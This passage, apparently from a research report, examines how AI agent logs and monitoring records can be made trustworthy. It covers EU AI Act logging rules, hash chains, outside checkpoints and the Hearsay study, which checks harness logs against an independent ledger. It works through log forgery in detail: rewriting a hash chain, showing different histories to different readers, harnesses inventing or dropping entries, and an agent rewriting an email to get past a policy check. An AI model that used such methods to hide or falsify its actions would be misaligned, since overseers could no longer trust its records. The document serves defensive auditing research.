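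The links run from the model to its reasoning, then to its output, then to the monitor. They leave out whether the monitor reads what the model wrote, as do Davies and Bearman's conditions for monitoring. This gap did not affect these studies, because Li and colleagues ran the open models themselves. A claim about a commercial provider's model would need that link, and an outsider would usually have to mark it as assumed.

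*Monitorability Is Trainable* has a similar gap. It divides monitoring failures into three kinds: reasoning that lacks the relevant information, reasoning that is hard to understand, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. The security jury is an example of the third kind. If someone had cut a revealing sentence from the stored file, a monitor's failure would look like the first kind, and researchers might blame the model for leaving the sentence out.

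### Other evidence a monitor can consult

A monitor can also compare the reasoning with the agent's actions. If the invoice agent's reasoning mentions only a search but the log contains a payment, the mismatch is suspicious even if the monitor cannot tell which entry is wrong. However, the harness usually writes both entries, so one fault could affect both. METR's advice to treat transcripts as untrusted applies to actions as well as reasoning.

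Tools that read a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numbers, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Success depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. That is encouraging if future models write less, although the tests covered only mathematics and question answering. Outsiders would benefit little, since a customer who cannot get a model's raw reasoning is unlikely to get its internal activity.

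In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translations are also oversight records, and for now only the company that built the model produces them.

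## Audit logs: what the rules require and what a cryptographic seal proves

Operators usually control the log of an agent's actions, much as model providers control its raw reasoning. European law will soon require many companies to keep such logs. Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to detect later changes to logs, but the logging articles of the EU's AI Act contain nothing about tampering or about the outside party on whom the strongest cryptographic seals depend.

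### What the rules require

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, every high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants, have to work out which events to log.

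Two other articles in the Act's 2024 text cover storage. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep its logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can make exceptions.

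The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

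The same regulation strengthens enforcement by letting the Commission's AI Office order companies to retain data, copy their records during inspections and fine them for supplying misleading information. These powers will apply to some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. They should discourage forgery, but the AI Office would have to notice a forgery before it could act, and the articles on logs do little to help it do so.

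Two draft standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The international one, published in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sets out common logging capabilities and a model of the information that logs should hold. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), includes requirements for choosing which events to log and for storing them. It also covers the instructions that providers give to deployers, according to the German technology association VDE. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standard connects the international one to the Act, so authorities will presume that a company following the European standard complies with the Act. Neither standard is final, and Zhao and colleagues, who compared logging guidance in September 2026, could not read either draft. Outsiders therefore cannot yet easily tell whether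 the standards will require protection against tampering.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further than the EU AI Act but creates no legal duty. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and deployers to add tamper evidence. They also write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. This overstates what EU law requires, because Article 12 of the Act, the most explicit example they cite, has no provision on tampering.

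| Rule | Records | Tamper evidence | Independent writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | System must be able to log automatically | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs kept for at least six months | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Draft logging standards | Required | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Singapore Consensus, auditability principle | Recommended | Recommended | Not mentioned |

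A company could therefore satisfy all three articles with an ordinary text file that its own staff can edit.

### Restricting who can write

The simplest protection is to stop people and programs from changing the log. An operator can send each entry to a separate computer, where the agent can add entries but not edit them. Write-once storage is stricter because it blocks all changes and deletions for a set period. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) recommends it for log archives.

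These measures work only if the agent cannot control the software that enforces them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four popular open-source agents that run on users' own computers, including OpenClaw. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. Operating systems separate these functions so that an attacker who takes over a program does not also control the rules that restrain it. If one of these agents stored its log where it could reach it, an attacker who took over the agent could probably edit the log too.

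Even when an operator sets up the restrictions properly, an administrator may be able to lift them and edit the log. An edited file looks like any other, so a later reader has to take the operator's word that nobody changed it. A cryptographic seal makes such changes detectable.

### A hash chain worked by hand

Suppose the wholesaler lets its invoice agent make payments, and the log lists four payments. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a much simpler one that multiplies the stored hash by 7, adds the amount paid, and keeps the last two digits.

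| Entry | Amount | Stored hash | Calculation | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 450 | 20 | 7 × 20 + 450 = 590 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 7 × 90 + 80 = 710 | 10 |
| 4 | 300 | 10 | 7 × 10 + 300 = 370 | 70 |

Someone now changes the second payment from 450 to 45. The hash of entry 2 becomes 85 (7 × 20 + 45 = 185), but entry 3 still stores 90, so the check between those two entries fails. The other checks pass. An auditor can see where the chain broke but cannot tell from the log what the original amount was.

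Someone who holds the whole log can repair the chain. They store 85 in entry 3, which changes that entry's hash to 75 (7 × 85 + 80 = 675). They then store 75 in entry 4, whose hash becomes 25 (7 × 75 + 300 = 825). Every check now passes, and nothing in the log shows that it ever recorded a payment of 450.

An outside auditor can expose the forgery with a checkpoint, a copy of a hash from the original chain. An auditor who had received the final hash, 70, would notice that the log now ends in 25. The hash from entry 2, 90, would also expose the change, but the hash from entry 1, 20, would not, because a checkpoint protects only the entries up to that point. The newest entry is especially exposed because no later entry stores its hash, so changing the fourth payment breaks no link.

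The two-digit hash is far too weak for real use. Changing 450 to 350, for example, would leave the hash of entry 2 at 90.

### Signatures and changing keys

If the harness signs the final hash, anyone rewriting the chain also needs the signing key. Birkholz and colleagues require software that builds a record during a conversation to sign it at defined checkpoints or at the end. A longer gap between signatures gives an intruder more time to edit entries unnoticed.

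An attacker who steals the key can forge records that nobody can distinguish from genuine ones. The thief can also backdate forgeries to get around the usual response of rejecting everything signed after the theft, because the signer's own software supplies the dates. A signer can exploit the same uncertainty to disown a genuine record by claiming that someone stole the key. Birkholz and colleagues therefore recommend outside timestamps, and point out that a signature alone does not stop the signer from denying a record later.

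In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described logs in which an intruder who steals the key cannot forge earlier entries, as did Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity. The logging program starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted party. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a short authentication code, then puts the key through a one-way function to produce the next key and deletes the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds only the current key, so they can forge entries from then on but cannot work backwards to the key for entry 999. The trusted party can derive every later key from the first one and check the whole log.

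Changing keys protects against an outsider who breaks in, or an agent that takes over its harness partway through a run. It offers less protection against the operator, who sets up the first key and could keep a copy. Like a hash chain, it does not on its own reveal that someone has deleted the newest entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts the limit that Schneier and Kelsey described: a log can preserve the history from before a break-in but cannot guarantee the truth of anything written afterwards.

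### Tree-structured logs and outside checkpoints

Checking one entry in a long hash chain takes a lot of work because the auditor needs all the entries between it and a trusted hash. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published a more efficient design that uses a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. The logging program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

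To prove that the second of the four payments is in the log, the operator supplies that entry, the hash of the first payment and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. The operator can also prove that a newer root covers all the older entries unchanged. Short proofs make frequent checks practical and let an auditor verify one payment without reading the rest.

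Someone who holds all the entries can still forge the log by building a new tree with a new root, so the trusted copy of the root has to be kept where the log's holder cannot change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several options. The operator can send signed hashes to its business partners, use a timestamping authority that certifies when it received a hash, submit the hash to a public log run by someone else, or publish it on a blockchain. None of these requires the operator to reveal the entries' contents.

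Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when two firms have already agreed on an auditor. Their argument for blockchains is reasonable, but some trust is still required, because a verifier has to learn from the operator which blockchain account publishes its hashes and get the records from whoever stores them.

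No checkpoint reveals an omitted action, and Dai and colleagues found that false logs sealed by the harness itself still verified.

### Certificate Transparency and conflicting histories

Tree-structured public logs already help to protect the web. When a browser connects securely to a site, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority confirming that a public key belongs to the site's domain. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate for a domain without the owner knowing. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified Certificate Transparency in 2013 to address this problem. It records certificates in public logs, where domain owners can look for any they never requested.

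Major browsers reject most certificates that lack a log's signed promise to include them, so an attacker gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. AI agents usually face no such check, since a payment goes through even if it is missing from the agent's log. Certificate Transparency is good evidence that large public logs are practical, but it captures nearly every certificate because of the browsers' rule as well as the cryptography.

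The log's operator could also be dishonest. It could show one version of the tree to browsers and another to domain owners, and each version would have a valid signature and pass every internal check. The wholesaler could do the same with the payment log, giving a customer the chain that ends in 70 and a regulator the one that ends in 25. Neither reader could detect the deception alone, but they would discover it if they compared the two numbers. Readers therefore need to exchange the hashes they receive or consult a single public copy.

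### Draft formats for agent records

Several groups are drafting formats for agent records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. These drafts create no legal duties, and each version expires after at most six months. The first version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft, for example, expired on 29 August 2026.

That draft defines a common format for messages, tool calls, results and reasoning. The format includes a signature over the whole record and has room for receipts from an outside log. A separate field names the program that made the recording, which helps a reader judge how far to trust the recording. The format can also hold reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted.

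Birkholz and colleagues compared 11 legal and industry frameworks and concluded that all of them require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. Their evidence doesn't support this, because the explicit requirements they list come from just four frameworks. Those four include rules for payment cards and US government cloud services, but not the AI Act. Elsewhere they match their signed record to Article 19 of the Act, but the duty on logs there covers who must keep them and for how long.

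Zhao and colleagues discuss a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group, the AI Identity Management System. The draft states that "[a]udit records MUST be tamper-evident", but its minimum fields include only the action the agent requested, not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore comply with the draft without showing whether the agent emailed the right person. Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance require a named second writer to record every class of consequential action, and that the two records be routinely compared.

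A third IETF draft uses a hash chain with optional signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that nobody has evaluated it and that it does not include publication on a blockchain.

### What one system costs and catches

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype called the Agent Flight Recorder. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the software versions in use and any agent that delegated the task. The prototype chains the events, groups them into trees of 100 and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain.

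It deliberately excludes the model's chain of thought because reasoning differs between providers and versions and may contain private or proprietary information, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A developer who wanted to monitor reasoning would need a separate record with its own protection.

In tests with 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a group of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds. These costs are negligible for most agents, since a single call to an online service usually takes much longer. (Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the system as adding about 48 microseconds, but that is its total recording time. The difference from a plain log is about 27.)

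Publishing the roots costs more, depending on how often the operator does it and where. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation required on a test network and used assumed fees to project the cost for 100,000 events:

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints, at one event per second | Cost on a secondary Ethereum network | Cost on the main Ethereum network |
|---|---|---|---|
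| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost of using a secondary network is therefore a weak reason to leave entries unprotected for long, but using the main network for routine logs would be hard to justify.

The researchers also tampered with a log at ten positions and recorded how often each level of protection revealed the change:

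| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later entry contained a hash that depended on it. The hash trees caught those changes too, because the system had already committed to the contents of each group of entries.

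The chain caught the interior edits only because the test left the later hashes unchanged. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute them, as in the worked example, so the high scores in the middle columns don't show that the chain would detect tampering by the operator. The last row is more informative because both histories were internally consistent and only the published roots exposed the second one.

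The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than plain text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of the system. An operator could also delay publishing a root to gain time for edits, so someone would have to watch for late roots. They suggest running the software that carries out tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

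### Deleting personal data from a sealed log

Agent logs can contain customers' names, passwords pasted into a message by mistake, and the results of database searches. A model's written reasoning may also include guesses about someone's health or political opinions. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, while auditors want detailed records kept for a long time. Where the two laws conflict, data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the Act's articles on logs do not explain how to decide a particular case. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, because that would satisfy most of the frameworks they compared. They also note that organisations must log who consulted a record, and that these access logs may contain personal data too.

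Deletion also creates a technical problem because it can look like tampering. If the wholesaler erased the amount in entry 2 of the payment log, nobody could recalculate that entry's hash, and the chain would fail verification. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by storing the contents of each event separately. The chain covers only a short record that includes a hash of the contents, so the operator can delete the contents without breaking the chain.

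The system encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the others private. The operator can also erase an event by making it impossible to decrypt. The system derives each event's key from a key for the whole group, so the operator has to destroy or replace the group key as well as delete the event's key. Otherwise, the system could produce the event's key again. Anyone who obtains the group key, including an authority that compels its disclosure, can read every event in the group.

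Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this kind of erasure satisfies data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. The hash may also reveal the erased contents if they were short and predictable, such as a name and an amount, because someone could hash likely guesses until one matched.

After an erasure, an auditor can still verify that an entry existed and where it came in the sequence, but not what the agent did or who approved it. Any claim that depends on those details cannot be checked unless another record contains them. If an operator lawfully erases its logs after seven months, a regulator who arrives in the eighth has no more evidence than if the operator had erased them to hide a violation. A deletion schedule fixed in advance would at least help the regulator tell the two cases apart.

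## Checking a log against a second record

A seal reveals only later changes to a log, so an auditor needs another record of the same run to check whether the log's writer omitted or invented anything. The most thorough test of this idea for AI agents is the Hearsay study, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026 and extended in November. The name comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove that conduct. Dai and colleagues argue that a log has the same weakness if no other writer corroborates it.

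### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They left out Claude Code because its source is not public. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen frameworks had nothing of the kind. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and in one case the harness also computed a checksum over its own entries. On a stricter scale, fourteen of the sixteen kept no lasting record of a session, or kept one that the harness rewrote or deleted in normal use.

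The language model Claude Sonnet 5 did this audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and gave the other partial credit. People checked only verdicts about other features. They agreed with Claude on 26 of 33, just short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so the study draws no conclusions about those features. The main finding therefore depends on models reading code, although two models are unlikely to have both missed something as conspicuous as an outside record.

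Draft standards can have the same gap. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, points out that an IETF draft for hash-chained agent logs provides for only one writer.

### False logs that verify and honest logs with gaps

Dai and colleagues tested whether a seal on a log reveals falsification by the program that writes it. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's harness falsify the log in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs because the harness had computed it over the false version. One would expect this from Zhao and colleagues' proof about seals and omitted actions.

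Logs also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The same loss occurs when a call contains an argument the harness doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5, the unmodified harness lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. In total, 37 of the 412 calls the model sent (9%) were missing from the logs.

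The problem depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same harness produced misleading logs on only 4 of 28 runs. An operator could therefore make its logs less complete by switching models, without changing the code that writes them.

The harness refused the missing calls, so they had no effect outside it. But a refused attempt can change how an auditor judges what came next. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around the policy. Nian and colleagues report that agent records often omit or poorly represent retries, error paths, approvals and handoffs between agents.

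Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs (9%) would mislead a reader, either because model output was missing or because the harness had stored its own text as the agent's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them and aider wrote two. The count excludes shortened tool outputs and last entries lost when a run reached its time limit. A reader who had only the logs could not tell which ones were misleading.

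### What readers can learn from a log alone

The study's benchmark measures how much a careful reader can learn from such a log. Of its fourteen coding tasks, eight recreate failures from real production incidents using invented data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Five agent harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) tried every task twice, with up to seven minutes for each attempt.

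| Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | Testing readers and developing the comparison method |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | Testing the method on unfamiliar logs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | Testing the method with every rule fixed beforehand |

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as examiners. An examiner received the log of one run and two items that the benchmark itself had produced: the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. It then described the agent's steps, named the fault and judged whether anyone had altered the log, quoting the passages it relied on. A program labelled each quotation by who had written it. Thirty-three people also did parts of the examiners' work.

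As examiners, Sonnet named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. None of them exceeded 17% when they had only the final code. Five people read one log per task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14 tasks.

The examiners were much worse at judging their own evidence. Sonnet classed 87% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but the program's figure was 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%. Even the program's count was lenient, because it included tool outputs that only the harness had recorded. Between 16% and 22% of the quotations came from material the harness had not written.

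To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made altered copies of 115 logs, each with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a Claude model shown both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Examiners then judged each version separately.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
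| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues treat Sonnet as the best of these readers. Gemini had the same gap between the share of altered logs it flagged and the share of clean logs it flagged, 43.5 percentage points, but it flagged two in five clean logs, and few auditors could work with that many false alarms. Sonnet flagged 5% of clean logs, and even that rate is a problem if tampering is rare. If 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, a reader with Sonnet's rates would flag about five of them, along with about 50 clean ones.

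The wording of the question mattered for invented entries. When the researchers asked Sonnet whether each of the deliberately false aider logs was a faithful account, it rejected all 14 that contained the invented statement. When they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times. The direct question did not help with omissions. Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 accurate ones, a difference too small to be useful.

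### Comparing the log with a ledger

Any harness has to call a model, run programs and change files to get work done. Dai and colleagues had a second writer log these events, meaning a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record. At the model, a separate program logs every request and reply. In the computing environment, another logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Later versions also log each program's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the program succeeded. Together these entries form a ledger with a hash chain and a timestamp from a public service.

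A program then compares the two records in both directions. It searches the log for each entry in the ledger, which finds omissions, and searches the ledger for each entry in the log, which finds inventions and changes. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent had such a ledger, and its log contained a changed search result, a missing payment and an invented line of reasoning:

| Event | Ledger | Harness's log | Result of the comparison |
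|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the payments database | Tool call | The same tool call | Match |
| Database's reply | "No matching payment" | "Paid on 3 March" | The log's version is not in the ledger |
| Payment of the invoice | Tool call | Nothing | The log omits the payment |
| Refusal to pay without approval | Nothing | A line of reasoning | The log contains a line that the model never sent |

The method needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format to divide the log into entries. It also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. The researchers discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls by running the comparison on untouched logs.

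The study concludes that a log becomes evidence when a second writer keeps a separate record, and that a better reader is not enough. Its results support the first claim more firmly than the second. Giving examiners the ledger barely changed how often they named the fault, but the researchers never asked them to use it to look for alterations. A model with both records might do well at that.

### How many alterations it finds

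The comparison exposed all 28 deliberately false aider logs. On the altered copies from the Sonnet runs it found 98 of 115, but the researchers had written the rules using those logs, and the program could compare each altered copy with its original. An auditor has one unfamiliar log and no original, so the other two sets of runs are a fairer test:

| | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
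| Added entries found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Changed entries found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entries found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Clean logs wrongly flagged | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions | 0 of 84 |

On the DeepSeek runs, the program flagged almost a third of the clean logs when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the ledger's record of model traffic has no copy of it. The researchers had already exempted this output for one log format. After reading the logs, they extended the exemption to two more formats, which removed most of the false alarms. Two narrower exemptions, one for cline and one for aider, left only one false alarm. A low count is to be expected, because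 the researchers fitted the later exemptions to these same logs.

They dealt with this by settling every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, and the program then wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean logs. It did report missing entries in 15 unaltered SWE-agent logs, but those entries really were missing. It overlooked four other logs that lacked a tool call. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

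The GPT-5.5 result is strong evidence that the rules work on a new model, but weaker evidence that they work on a new harness, because the researchers had already written exemptions for all three formats. An auditor working with an unfamiliar format will probably get false alarms at first.

The researchers later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The program wrongly flagged none of the 56 clean logs and found 52 of 56 alterations. It found five of those 52 only after the researchers changed how they decoded opencode's database, because their planned script failed to read it properly.

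In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules tried to add false entries without being detected. The original checks caught 65 of its 100 attempts. A repaired version caught all 50 in the second round, but it raised a few false alarms on cline's logs.

The method takes few computing resources to run. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The researchers' implementation took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. Passing model traffic through the logging program typically added about a millisecond per call.

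### When the ledger could be wrong

A ledger of model traffic contains whatever the harness sends the model, including false statements. The researchers set up 14 runs in which the harness would report any failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. A test failed in 11 of those runs, and the harness misreported it each time. The false result appeared in both the log and the ledger, so the two agreed. Checking the test program's exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs and flagged nothing in 14 normal ones. Two matching records are therefore weak evidence if both got their information from the harness.

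The operator is a harder problem because it runs the ledger and could rewrite it. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those also matched, but nobody outside the operator's control could confirm the other 158. Dai and colleagues concede that without such a copy, the ledger only shows whether the operator's records are consistent with one another.

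A provider's copy contains what the model received and wrote, but not what programs did on the operator's computers. It also helps only if the provider and the operator are separate parties. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was both, so its stored copies of the model calls would not have been an independent check.

Both records would miss some events. If a harness changed the last tool output of a run, the ledger would have only the exit code to compare with it. The comparison also leaves out the harness's instructions to the model, because no other party can confirm them. For the invoice agent, the ledger could show that the harness ran a payment program that reported success, but only the bank could confirm that money had moved. If the model's provider sent summaries of the model's reasoning, the ledger would contain only the summaries.

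The study also covers only short coding tasks under one operator, and most of its altered logs contain a single change. An agent that works for days, or hands parts of its task to other agents, would produce far more entries to match. Nobody has yet shown how often the comparison would raise false alarms on such logs.

### PeerReview: every party keeps a log

Computer scientists were using separately kept records to hold machines to account long before AI agents existed. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust one another. It works in three stages:

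1. A computer that sends a message logs it and attaches a signed hash of its log so far. The recipient logs the message too, and returns a signed hash of its own log. Each now holds evidence of what the other must have recorded.
2. Every computer has witnesses, which are other computers assigned to check it. They collect the hashes it has signed and request its log. If it has dropped an entry or keeps different logs for different partners, the log won't fit those hashes.
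3. The witnesses run a reference copy of the computer's software on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the computer has departed from its instructions.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correctly working one, the system eventually exposes a culprit or leaves it under permanent suspicion. They also prove that a correctly working computer can always disprove a false accusation, which gives honest operators their own reason to want an outside record.

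The first guarantee requires that a computer or at least one of its witnesses works correctly. A faulty computer can escape exposure if only its accomplices see what it did. If a computer doesn't respond, its witnesses can suspect a fault but can't prove one, since the message may be late. The system also cannot verify information from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. *TNIC* (2025) reimplements PeerReview on trusted network hardware, which can reduce the number of messages, but it still assumes that a computer or at least one of its witnesses works correctly.

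PeerReview adds far more overhead than the Hearsay ledger. In a test based on traffic from a real email service, giving each computer five witnesses raised its average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers that each had two witnesses handled about a third of their normal load, though they could almost reach full speed in short bursts if the witnesses delayed their checks until quieter periods.

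The third stage is hard to apply to AI agents because it works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and a language model's output is usually partly random. *AUDITA* describes a successor to PeerReview, called CSAR, that handles randomness by also logging the random choices. An auditor would still need to run the same model, which a commercial provider may not allow. The first stage is also hard to apply, because the databases and websites that agents use don't return signed hashes of their logs. Dai and colleagues, who cite PeerReview as a precursor, avoid both difficulties by comparing records without rerunning anything and by placing the second writer between the harness and everything it communicates with.

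### What makes two writers independent

Two logs written by different programs are independent only if the audited party cannot add to the second log or change it. In the first two sets of Hearsay runs, each harness had credentials that would have let it add entries to the ledger, although none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two programs separate accounts and blocked every network route except the one through the logging program.

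That block also met another requirement, that the agent cannot act without going through the second writer. None of the 84 runs made an outside connection. The requirement is harder to meet outside a sealed test environment, and Zhao and colleagues advise operators to route consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control, such as a mail gateway. The second writer must also record events directly, because a mail gateway that copied its delivery records from the agent's log would provide no check on that log.

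Who should keep the second record depends on whom the auditor doubts. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest dedicated machines when one organisation oversees the whole system, business partners when several organisations are involved, and customers when they rely on someone else's service. For the invoice agent, a regulator who doubted the wholesaler could use records kept by the model's provider as well as the bank.

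The auditor also has to match entries in the two records. The Hearsay method compares their full text, so the ledger duplicates any personal data in the log. Zhao and colleagues instead propose giving each action an identifier that appears in both records, and limiting the second record to the fields needed to check the claim. The bank's statement is already a narrow record of this kind. An auditor could use it to find a payment missing from the invoice agent's log without learning anything else about the run, but could not use it to tell whether someone had changed the result of the database search.

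## Evaluation transcripts and outside assessments

An auditor who has an agent's log can look for a second record to compare it with, but someone reading a published evaluation usually has only a score and a description of the test. Several people and programs write the records behind that score, and the reader has to trust almost all of them.

### From the model to the published score

Suppose the wholesaler is choosing a model for its invoice agent. It reads that one model completed 92% of 500 bookkeeping tasks and never made an unapproved payment.

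| Link | What the testers do | What the wholesaler takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Choose a model and its settings | The model it can rent is the one they tested |
| Test environment | Set up the tasks, tools and instructions | The tasks worked, and the agent had no help or shortcut that the report omits |
| Transcript | Let the harness save each run | The harness saved every run, and every step as it happened |
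| Scorer | Have a program or a model grade each run | The scorer applied the stated rule to the right transcript |
| Reviewer | Have people or models read some transcripts | The reviewers read enough to notice anything that made the score misleading |
| Report | Decide what to publish | The report covers all the runs and omits nothing that would change the conclusion |

The wholesaler cannot even check that it is renting the model described in the report. It sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and a cheaper model might give answers that look just as good. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that professional evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves to customers.

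The system that was tested and the system in use can differ without any dishonesty, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

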